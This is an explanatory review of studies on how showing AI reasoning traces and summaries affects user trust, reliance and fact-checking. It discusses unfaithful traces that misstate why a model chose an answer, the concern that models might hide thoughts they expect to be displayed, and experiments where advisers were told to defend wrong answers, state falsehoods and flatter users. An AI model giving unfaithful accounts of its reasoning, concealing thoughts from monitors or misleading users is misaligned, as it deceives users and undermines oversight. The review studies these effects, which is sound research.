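# Visible AI reasoning: its effects on user trust, fact-checking decisions and the use of human knowledge

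## What does an AI system show when it shows its reasoning, and how is trust in it measured?

Visible AI reasoning is text that an AI system presents to its user as an account of how it reached an answer. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that write replies piece by piece. Since 2024 developers have also offered reasoning models, which generate working text, often at length, before the reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have all let users see some version of this working text. Researchers want to know whether reading it raises people's trust in the system, helps them catch its mistakes, especially when checking facts, and leads them to set aside knowledge that only they have.

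Research on visible AI reasoning grew out of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, argue that language models have reversed the field's original problem. Earlier systems were narrow and reliable, but nobody could see how they worked, so an explanation was useful if it made users trust them more. Language models explain themselves fluently whatever the question but are not guaranteed to be right, so an explanation that increases trust may do harm.

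### Trace, summary and post-hoc explanation

A reasoning display is any text that a system presents to a user as its reasoning, whatever the text's relation to the actual computation. That covers some very different things. Take an invented case in which a user asks whether the summit of Mount Everest is the point on the Earth's surface farthest from the Earth's centre. (It isn't.)

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer, in unedited form. Here it might run:

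> Everest is the highest mountain, at 8,849 m, so yes. Wait, that's height above sea level, and the question is about distance from the Earth's centre. The Earth bulges at the equator. Chimborazo in Ecuador is 6,263 m high and almost on the equator. The bulge should more than make up the difference. So no, it's Chimborazo.

A reasoning summary is a shortened rewriting of the trace:

> Comparing height above sea level with distance from the Earth's centre. Allowing for the equatorial bulge, Chimborazo comes out ahead of Everest.

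A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer already stands:

> No. Because the Earth bulges at the equator, the summit of Chimborazo lies about two kilometres farther from the centre than the summit of Everest.

All of them support the same correct answer, but only the trace shows that the first answer was "yes" and that the decisive step was a guess ("should more than make up") rather than a calculation. The post-hoc explanation is the best argument, but it contains a figure that appears nowhere in the trace and doesn't show where the answer came from.

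The text shown as an AI system's reasoning can come from a different model than the one that answered. In one experiment, Palod and colleagues took the traces and answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose intermediate text anyone can read. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the summaries and DeepSeek V3 to write post-hoc explanations of R1's answers. Other researchers show participants a step-by-step justification without reporting how they obtained it, and the neutral word for such text is "rationale".

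### What users see in late 2026

The big commercial products offer summaries of the trace, and Anthropic is the most explicit about this. According to *Thinking*, its guide for developers who build on Claude, the text they receive is "never the raw chain of thought" (another name for the trace). A separate model writes the summary, and with the current models developers get one only if they ask for it. The Claude app shows an expandable "Thinking" section above the answer. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes this as a summary and adds that reviewing it "can be valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". The text occasionally breaks off with a notice because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in it.

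OpenAI likewise withholds the raw text and gives developers a summary on request, according to the June 2026 version of its guide *Reasoning models*. The guide's sample summary is for a question about the capital of France. It includes the thought that, since Paris is known for its art and culture, it might be nice to "add just a hint of that charm", but the six-word answer does not do so.

OpenAI's documentation of what the ChatGPT app shows is less complete. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* said that users would see a "Thinking trace" whenever they chose the reasoning mode themselves, but not always when the app switched to it briefly. This trace was probably a summary rather than the full reasoning, since OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* had said of the earlier models o3 and o4-mini that reasoning is "only exposed to users in summarized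 form". The newer help page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, explains how to set the amount of thinking but not what text users get to read. It says that an answer may now begin while the thinking continues, so a user may be reading the conclusion before the reasoning is complete.

On request, Google's interface for developers returns what Google's *Gemini thinking* calls "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Google describes the summaries of its Gemini 3 models in nearly the same terms. Google used to show the raw text, and developers complained when it stopped. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quoted the product manager Logan Kilpatrick as replying that the share of people who read the thoughts in the Gemini app "is very small". If that is still true, experiments that show the text to every participant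 measure its effect on people who read it, which most users don't do.

The companies' reasons for withholding the trace have little to do with helping users judge answers. OpenAI cites safety. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts the full reasoning to hinder distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output without permission. When Anthropic made the thought process visible in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, it called the feature a "research preview" and raised the more speculative worry that models might learn to hide thoughts they expect to be displayed.

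Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide complete traces. Examples include DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, although OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing the raw text to end users. For *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare full traces with summaries, but GPT-5 gave them only summaries, so they took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b. They then kept only test questions on which the two models scored equally well, which controls for accuracy but not for other differences between the models, such as how clearly each one writes.

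### Whether the text is true to the process

A display is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but it may not be. A model generates its trace as it does any other text, as a likely continuation of the text so far, and nothing in that procedure forces the words to match the computation that settles the answer. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces were not faithful records, and other work in which models reached correct answers through traces with no sensible meaning. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026) write, "Exported reasoning text does not reveal internal computation."

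Suppose the user in the Everest case had added, "I'm fairly sure it's Chimborazo." The model might then name Chimborazo because the user suggested it, while the trace mentions only geographical facts. The trace would give a false account of why the model chose that answer, even though every sentence in it was true.

Readers need a faithful text to check the system's process, but not to check its answer. They can check the answer by finding out whether the Earth bulges at the equator and whether Chimborazo stands there, and an unfaithful text is as useful for this as a faithful one. But if they want to know whether the system relied on evidence or on the user's hint, the text has to be faithful. A summary can fail here in two ways, because the trace can differ from the computation and the summary can differ from the trace. Anthropic's advice about verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion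 concerns the process, and Anthropic offers a summary for this purpose.

Fernandes and colleagues leave faithfulness aside. They reason that people respond to the words on the screen, so researchers can study the effect on users without knowing how the words relate to the computation.

### Audit or persuasion

On the hopeful view, readers check the steps, find a wrong date or a misread question, and reject the answer. For this to work, the error must be visible in the text and the reader must know enough to notice it. For example, readers who remember that the Earth bulges at the equator can see the flaw in "Everest is the highest mountain, so its summit is farthest from the centre", but the argument will seem sound to everyone else.

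The pessimistic view is that fluent text persuades people whatever its quality. Psychologists call the ease with which people read something "processing fluency", and people tend to take it as a sign that the text is sound or that they have understood it. Fernandes and colleagues cite findings that fluent explanations make readers feel they understand more even when their comprehension has not improved. They also cite work on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content and can still influence how much people trust a system.

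On both views, people should accept right answers at least as often when they see reasoning. The views differ on wrong answers, which people should accept less often if they audit the reasoning and more often if it merely persuades them. An overall increase in trust therefore can't show which view is correct. Each view may also hold for some readers and texts. Before collecting data, Fernandes and colleagues registered predictions that drew on both. They expected reasoning to raise trust because fluent text inflates perceived understanding, and to improve people's answers because an explanation can support hard thinking.

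### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards the system or its answer. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether they accept it, reject it, or change a decision because of it. Biswas and Lin take this distinction from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It matters because attitude and behaviour can differ. A person may trust a system and still check everything it says, or follow a system they think little of because they don't have time to check.

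Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it. Palod and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate their trust and confidence after each of eight science and mathematics problems, and rate the system as a whole at the end. To measure behaviour as well, they asked participants to judge whether the AI's answer was correct and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason not to accept the answer without checking it.

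Outside the laboratory, researchers have records only of users' behaviour, and those records are limited. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When a reply followed a checkable claim or recommendation, they used a language model to label it as accepting, checking or challenging. A user who silently consulted a search engine and then carried on chatting would count as accepting. Biswas and Lin state that the labels describe visible acts, not private trust.

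Experiments most often measure behaviour by the agreement rate, the share of final human decisions that match the AI's recommendation. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because people would often have given the same answer alone. To isolate the influence of the advice, researchers need either to record each person's answer before showing the advice or to include a comparison group that never sees it.

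Agreement also includes accepting both right and wrong advice. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the overreliance rate, which is the share of *wrong* answers that people accept. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI errs. Despite its name, it measures people's judgments rather than their attitudes.

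Calibration is the match between trust or confidence and actual accuracy. A person who is 80% confident in each of a system's answers is well calibrated on average if the system is right 80% of the time, but still cannot tell which answers to reject. Calibration can also describe people's confidence in themselves. Fernandes and colleagues compared how well participants thought they had done with how well they had actually done.

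### When more agreement helps

In a hypothetical example, a reasoning display raises acceptance of right answers from 85% to 95%, and acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 70%. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Whether the display leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right, as a count over 100 answers shows.

| AI right, out of 100 | Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions | Agreement rate |
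|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | no | 68 | 10 | 78 | 78% |
| 80 | yes | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90% |
| 50 | no | 42.5 | 25 | 67.5 | 67.5% |
| 50 | yes | 47.5 | 15 | 62.5 | 82.5% |

With the better AI, correct decisions rise from 78 to 82. With the worse one they fall from 67.5 to 62.5, although the display and the readers are the same. (That the agreement rate equals the number of correct decisions in the rows without a display is an accident of the 50% figure.)

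If the AI is right with probability *p*, the display changes the share of correct decisions by 0.10*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. This counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the display does more good than harm only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Even the better AI in the table is right less often than that.

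The readers did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either case. They accepted right answers 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the display, but only 25 points more often with it. The gain with the better AI came entirely from relying more on a system that was usually right.

By choosing the share of wrong answers, an experimenter influences the result. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right AI answers and four wrong ones, because people who trusted everything from a near-perfect AI could appear discerning. The models that Fernandes and colleagues used were right on five of the ten test questions. Both designs are sensible for testing whether people can spot errors. But text that only makes people more likely to accept AI answers looks worse when the AI is right half the time than when it is right nine times in ten. Separate acceptance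 rates for right and wrong answers are therefore more informative than total accuracy.

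## Do people trust an AI system more when they can see its reasoning?

People who see an AI system's reasoning tend to rate it as slightly more trustworthy than people who see only its answers. The fullest evidence comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who compared full reasoning traces and summaries with bare answers. They found that trust was higher with either kind of text, but problem-solving was no better. The reason for the higher trust is much less clear.

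### Law-school problems with a chatbot at hand

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 570 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed data from 559 of them. Each participant solved ten logic problems of the kind used in the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One problem asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult an AI in a chat window beside the problems at least once per problem before moving on, and could ask it as many more questions as they liked.

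The answer-only group (187 people) saw only the chatbot's final answer. The full-trace group (183) watched the whole trace appear, then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The summary group (189) saw a short summary with the answer directly below it. After the last problem, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, and estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved.

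| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more than the answer-only group did (p = .030 for the full trace and p = .011 for the summary, adjusted for the number of comparisons). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect. Trust didn't differ significantly between the full-trace and summary groups (p = .941).

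The extra trust did not lead to more correct answers. The summary group did about as well as the answer-only group, and the full-trace group did clearly worse. All three groups scored higher than the 5.00 that each AI model scored alone. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot helped, or by how much.

A display that raises trust probably moves it in the wrong direction on problems this hard for the AI. The models had got half of these problems right. After each problem, the two groups that saw reasoning rated their confidence in the model's answer from 0 to 100, and their ratings averaged 78 and 77. A slider setting isn't exactly a probability, but these ratings are far above the models' accuracy. The answer-only group didn't rate its confidence in each answer, though its trust rating was also well above the midpoint of the scale.

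In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, all three groups believed they had solved about eight problems (p = .561 for any difference), and their confidence in individual answers didn't differ reliably either. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most. Its overestimate was 0.70 problems larger than the answer-only group's because it solved 0.72 fewer problems. These results don't support the paper's statement that exposure to traces "inflates participants' confidence in their own performance".

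People's estimates of their own scores barely tracked their actual scores in any group. The correlation was about 0.10 with the answer only, 0.07 with the full trace and 0.10 with the summary. The trace may have kept people from noticing that they did worse, but those who saw no reasoning were just as bad at judging how they had done.

### How clean is the comparison?

The full-trace group's chatbot ran on gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups' chatbots ran on GPT-5. The two models had equal total scores, but they may have failed on different problems, or one model's arguments for its wrong answers may have been more convincing than the other's. The full-trace group's lower scores may therefore be due more to gpt-oss-20b than to reading a full trace.

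Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped participants, because it gave them time to form their own view before the AI's answer could influence them. They therefore consider the harm they found from the full trace to be, if anything, an underestimate. But participants may have treated the button as just one more thing to click through. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the button while keeping the text fixed, and Fernandes and colleagues propose one along those lines.

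Neither problem affects the comparison between the summary and the bare answer, because GPT-5 produced both and neither group had a button. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that seeing reasoning raises trust, but it has two weak points.

One difference between the groups was that participants who saw reasoning also had to rate its usefulness, its fit with the answer and their confidence in the model after every problem. They had therefore judged the AI's reasoning ten times before they reached the trust questionnaire, while the answer-only group had not judged it at all. Making these judgments could have raised or lowered their trust.

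The answer-only chatbot was also an unusual comparison. Ordinary chatbots explain their answers at least briefly, whether or not they show any "thinking", but this one did not. On a workload questionnaire, the answer-only group rated its frustration at 38 out of 100, compared with 30 with the full trace and 29 with the summary. Some of the apparent gain from showing reasoning may therefore reflect annoyance at getting no explanation. Testing a chatbot that gave its normal explanation, with and without a reasoning summary, would better reflect what commercial products do.

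### Does easy reading explain the rise?

Fernandes and colleagues favour the explanation that people mistake processing fluency, or ease of reading, for quality. This effect is best known from experiments on repetition, in which people read a statement more easily if they have seen it before and are then more likely to judge it true. When they don't recognise the statement, they have no obvious explanation for the ease, so they take it as a sign of truth. Reasoning that is easy to read could likewise raise users' trust and their opinion of their own work, whether or not the reasoning is good.

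To look for such a mechanism, Fernandes and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the routes by which it might travel. They considered two routes from the display to overestimation. One ran through trust. The other ran through "hedonic appeal", the part of a user-experience questionnaire that covers how interesting, exciting and novel people found the system. With everything in standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), the calculation goes like this:

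1. Estimate how much the display raised each rating. Trust rose by 0.26 with the full trace and 0.30 with the summary. Hedonic appeal rose by 0.45 with either.
2. Estimate how strongly each rating goes with overestimation among people who saw the same display and gave the same score on the other rating. The figure was 0.15 for hedonic appeal (p = .007) and 0.09 for trust (p = .13).
3. Multiply along each route. For hedonic appeal this gives 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.067. Refitting the model to 5,000 random resamples of the data gave a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.129 for the full trace, which excludes zero. The interval for the route through trust did not exclude zero.

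Fernandes and colleagues conclude that hedonic appeal, not trust, carries the path to overestimation, and they take this as support for the fluency account.

Step 2 doesn't establish that hedonic appeal raises self-estimates. The researchers chose which display each participant saw, so the display can be the cause of the higher ratings in step 1, but they didn't control how exciting each participant found the chatbot. A person who rates everything generously will praise the chatbot and also guess a high score. A person who feels that the test went well may look back more warmly on the chatbot. Either would produce a positive figure in step 2 even if hedonic appeal had no effect on self-estimates. Participants gave both their ratings and their estimates after the last problem, so the timing doesn't settle which came first. A mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed route, and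 it can count against a route if an expected association is missing. Showing that the route is real would require an experiment that varies the chatbot's appeal directly.

The evidence that hedonic appeal, rather than trust, explains overestimation is also weak. The two ratings correlate at 0.65, so they largely pick out the same people. When trust is entered alone, it predicts overestimation about as well (0.18) as hedonic appeal does (0.20), and the full trace then has an indirect effect through trust. When two measures overlap this much, one can appear to be the better predictor just because its questionnaire is slightly more precise.

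The effect through this route is small, at 0.067 standard deviations, or about a seventh of a problem in a set of ten. With the full trace, that is roughly a fifth of the total effect on overestimation, and most of the rest passes through neither rating. With the summary, Fernandes and colleagues report that the two ratings fully account for the effect, but there may have been no effect to account for, because the summary group's overestimate didn't differ reliably from the answer-only group's (p = .546).

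These results don't refute the fluency account, which may well be true, but the experiment did not measure how easy the text was to read, and excitement is only an indirect measure of ease. Measures more closely related to ease gave mixed results. The full-trace group rated the system higher on clarity, efficiency and ease of use than the answer-only group did, which fits the account, but overall workload and a separate usability score showed no difference. About one in ten people in the full-trace group described the trace as a burden, too long or too confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Even so, the group as a whole trusted the AI as much as the summary group did.

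A different reason length might matter is that readers take a long explanation as a sign of thoroughness. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The equal trust in full traces and summaries seems to be evidence against this, but those texts also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

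Checking the reasoning could also raise trust, if people read it and found it sound. Participants' written comments suggest that a minority did this. Fernandes and colleagues found that 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. Another 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group mostly took the AI's answer, including one participant who "just followed exactly what it suggested". Most of the others used the text as a guide through the problem, which could mean reading carefully or just agreeing with each step. The researchers didn't sort the answer-only group's comments, so we don't know whether seeing the reasoning made any of these habits more common.

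### Thinking text with no reasoning in it

If trust rises only because people check the reasoning, a text with nothing to check should not change trust. An experiment from January 2026 comes close to testing this, although its purpose was to study how visible thinking affects people who bring personal problems to a chatbot.

The 234 participants each described two problems of their own, one about a habit and one about their feelings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replied with a suggestion. For 77 participants, the suggestion came without any visible thinking. The rest first saw a panel for five seconds, with a moving animation and one or two sentences of "thinking". Of these, 77 read emotionally supportive sentences that promised empathy without judgment, and 80 read expertise-supportive sentences that promised reliable knowledge and expert guidance.

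The researchers had told GPT-4o to describe what the chatbot "aims to uphold, not the exact reply", and they used the same instructions to generate the suggestion in all three groups. The panel therefore displayed reasoning only in a very loose sense. It contained no steps or facts, so readers couldn't use it to judge whether the suggestion was good.

After each conversation participants rated the chatbot on sliders from 0 to 100. The score of interest is called "understanding and trust".

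| Visible thinking | Understanding and trust | Perceived empathy | Warmth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 45.8 | 4.0 |
| Emotionally supportive | 65.4 | 55.6 | 4.7 |
| Expertise-supportive | 71.6 | 52.2 | 4.2 |

Expertise-supportive thinking raised the combined score for understanding and trust by 9.9 points over no thinking (p = .033). Emotionally supportive thinking made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic but didn't reliably raise this score. The score is an imperfect measure of trust because only one of its four statements is "I trusted the chatbot", while the others concern whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of the chatbot's competence didn't differ reliably between the groups, although a promise of expertise should have raised them.

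The experiment is too small to establish that the content of the thinking matters and its mere presence doesn't, even though only one kind had a clear effect. The two kinds of thinking differ by 6.3 points, with a rough 95% interval of about −1 to 14, calculated from the published standard errors. The interval for emotionally supportive thinking compared with none is about −4 to 11. Any thinking panel may raise trust a little, with a promise of expertise adding to it, or only the promise may matter.

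The five-second pause also complicates the comparison, because only the groups with a panel sat through it. Some participants took the pause as evidence of effort. One said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". To separate the effect of the text from that of the pause, the researchers would have needed a group that watched the animation without any text.

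Still, the expertise result suggests that reasoning displays can earn trust without giving people anything to verify, since a promise, possibly helped by a pause, was enough. One participant took the panel as confirmation that the chatbot's information came from sources it considered reliable, but the researchers had only instructed the model to stress reliable knowledge. The promise also disappointed some participants, who expected a strategic, personal reply after reading it and got a basic suggestion.

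### How large is the rise, and where is it absent?

In the LSAT experiment, trust was 0.19 points higher with the full trace and 0.22 points higher with the summary than with the answer alone, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. An increase of about this size would result if one person in five rated the AI a full point higher and everyone else's rating stayed the same. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the summary group would give a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen person from the answer-only group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A rough 95% interval for the summary's effect runs from 0.07 to 0.37 points, so the true effect could be trivial or as large as about 1.7 times the estimate.

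Trust rose by about 0.37 standard deviations with expertise-supportive thinking, somewhat more than the 0.30 with the summary. But the interval for this rise is also wide, from about 2 to 18 points out of 100. Both experiments measured trust within a single session, and some of the appeal of visible reasoning may be novelty, which would wear off for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) also reports a rise in trust among 752 people playing hiring managers. However, the participants' rates of agreement with the AI are evidence about reliance more than attitude.

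Visible reasoning does not always raise trust. Showing a full trace raised trust no more than showing a summary, and a promise of empathy did not reliably raise it compared with saying nothing. Trust fell with PaperTrail, an interface that shows an AI's claims beside the evidence for them. This may be because readers can compare a claim with its evidence and find the evidence inadequate, whereas they cannot check a promise of expertise this way.

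## Does reading the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The most direct evidence comes from Palod and colleagues, who conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept an AI's answers whether or not the answers are right. But in their data, people who read the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The groups were too small to settle the question.

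### Exam problems beyond the reader's reach

Palod and colleagues took their problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Their participants were high-school graduates on Prolific who had studied some physics, chemistry and mathematics but could seldom solve problems this hard. They chose this mismatch deliberately, because people who can work out an answer themselves don't need the AI's reasoning, and little can be learned about its effect from their judgments.

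Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied at random. Participants first said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem given time, or couldn't solve it. They then saw R1's answer and judged whether it was correct. There were five groups of about 25 people:

- The answer-only group saw no reasoning.
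- The full-trace group saw R1's unedited trace.
- The summary group saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words.
- The one-sided group saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct.
- The two-sided group saw post-hoc reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

One problem asked for the value of an integral. The trace contained the whole calculation, several rechecks, and a closing passage on formatting the reply. The summary reduced the hardest part to "After performing the necessary calculations", so readers had nothing to check at that step. The two-sided explanation gave a correct derivation and then listed possible errors, such as a wrong sign, without attributing any to R1.

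### The headline claim against the figures

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

| Display | Answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
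| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues claim the opposite in their introduction, where they write that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with that group. They attribute the group's high false trust to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups somewhat.

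Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers show where the help lay. (Some of these percentages differ by a point or so between the paper's tables.)

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
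| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Acceptance of right answers was 14.6 points higher with the trace than without it, while acceptance of wrong answers was practically the same. If the trace persuaded people regardless of correctness, it should have raised both by similar amounts. The results for the one-sided explanation are a little closer to that pattern, since acceptance was higher for both kinds of answer, but the increase was 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones.

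People who read the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. So did people who read the summary, by smaller margins. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided explanation had this effect, which doesn't match the summary results. Their unfavourable view of the trace makes more sense as a comparison with the two-sided explanation, because trace readers accepted 54% of the wrong answers and readers of the two-sided explanation accepted 47%.

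But trace readers also accepted more of the right answers, and the two groups told right from wrong about equally well. Trace readers were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. When an AI is right half the time, that willingness doesn't change the number of correct judgments. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, trace readers would judge about 69% of answers correctly, and readers of the two-sided explanation about 65%. Someone who accepted every answer would do better than either group, judging 80% correctly. If the AI were usually wrong, readers of the two-sided explanation would judge more answers correctly than trace readers.

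### What groups of 25 can show

With about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones per group, chance alone can move these percentages a long way. The published rates allow a rough calculation of 95% intervals for the trace's effect compared with the answer alone:

- The increase in acceptance of right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.
- The effect on acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14.
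- The difference between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right from wrong, grew by about 15 points, with an interval from −4 to 34.

These intervals treat every judgment as independent, but each participant made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The trace probably made people accept more right answers. It is unclear whether it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the last interval includes zero. An experiment would need at least 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one observed.

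The paper's significance tests compare every other display with the two-sided explanation but don't compare the trace with the answer alone, so they don't resolve this. In the statistical model behind these tests, which allows for differences between people and between problems, the trace didn't differ significantly from the two-sided explanation in correct judgments (p = .933), acceptance of wrong answers (p = .139) or acceptance of right ones (p = .072).

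Two results did favour the two-sided explanation, but neither is secure. Its readers made more correct judgments than the answer-only group (p = .032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the one-sided explanation (p = .017). When Palod and colleagues compared the raw percentages, the intervals for both differences included zero. The statistical model's intervals are also narrower than they would be if all the judgments were independent, whereas accounting for repeated judgments by the same people normally makes intervals wider.

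The answer-only and two-sided groups each accepted about 110 of 192 answers. The published percentages imply that the two-sided group accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, so its advantage over no explanation rests on a small number of judgments. Two-sided explanations remain promising, but this experiment doesn't establish that they work better than traces.

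### Feeling helped and being helped

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83%), which a different model had written afterwards to defend the first model's answer. The figures were 72% for the two-sided explanations, 64% for the summaries and 57% for the traces.

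Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. But finding a trace helpful was only a weak sign that the answer was right. Participants found the trace helpful for about 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones, as estimated from the published figures. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% when they didn't. Participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

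A trace might be harder to follow when the model is failing, and readers who can't check the mathematics might still notice this. Even a weak sign of this kind could account for some of the trace's apparent benefit. Palod and colleagues didn't test this, but their results for people with different levels of knowledge are compatible with it. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, 59% of judgments were correct with the trace and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer, 64% were correct with the trace and 80% with the answer alone. Few participants probably knew the answers, so the second comparison may be mostly noise.

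### A wrong adviser that keeps its influence

People might need less help from the text if they could learn from experience which systems to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

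The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to state falsehoods. In the first four conversations, the adviser always defended the right answer for some participants and always defended the wrong one for others. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's original answer, so anyone who ended up agreeing with it had changed their answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

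| Participants' view of the fifth question | Feedback | Switched to an adviser that had been right | Switched to an adviser that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | no | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser lost no influence after being wrong four times in a row. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, p = .351.) The unsure participants were easily swayed, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But the confident participants had started with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%, so everyone in that group who switched ended up with a wrong answer.

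Feedback helped, but many people still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Unsure participants who received feedback rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer.

Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. The AI was defending the right answer in most of those conversations, which inflated the figure. In the group whose adviser defended the right answer only half the time, 74% switched on the first question. After that, seeing the adviser get answers right raised reliance little, if at all, but seeing it make mistakes lowered reliance.

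### Do arguments expose errors or cover them?

Jones and colleagues tested something related in their third experiment, though they didn't show anyone a reasoning trace. Half of the participants discussed each question with the AI, which argued for its answer. The other half saw a single message that gave the answer without reasons.

On the fifth question, where the AI was always wrong, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after the bare message. People can be argued out of correct beliefs. But the conversations contained more than arguments, and across the experiments participants were more likely to switch if the AI's first message flattered them.

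The earlier questions, on which the AI could be right or wrong, give a less gloomy picture. Among participants who received no feedback and initially disagreed with the AI, these were the shares who switched:

| Form of advice | AI defended the right answer | AI defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but the effect was much larger for right ones. Similarly, in Palod's figures, the trace mainly raised acceptance of right answers. The comparison is imperfect because each adviser was either right on all of these questions or wrong on all of them, and participants might have noticed its quality along the way. On the first question alone, the acceptance rates after a conversation were 65% and 59%, too close to show a real difference.

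Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in all four experiments where the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record. Right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones only among people who were already confident. At 90% confidence, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about one point at 50% confidence.

Most of this advantage arose because people who were confident and correct became harder to mislead. That fits the hopeful view of visible reasoning. There were also many errors to catch, as the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% of those where it defended a right one.

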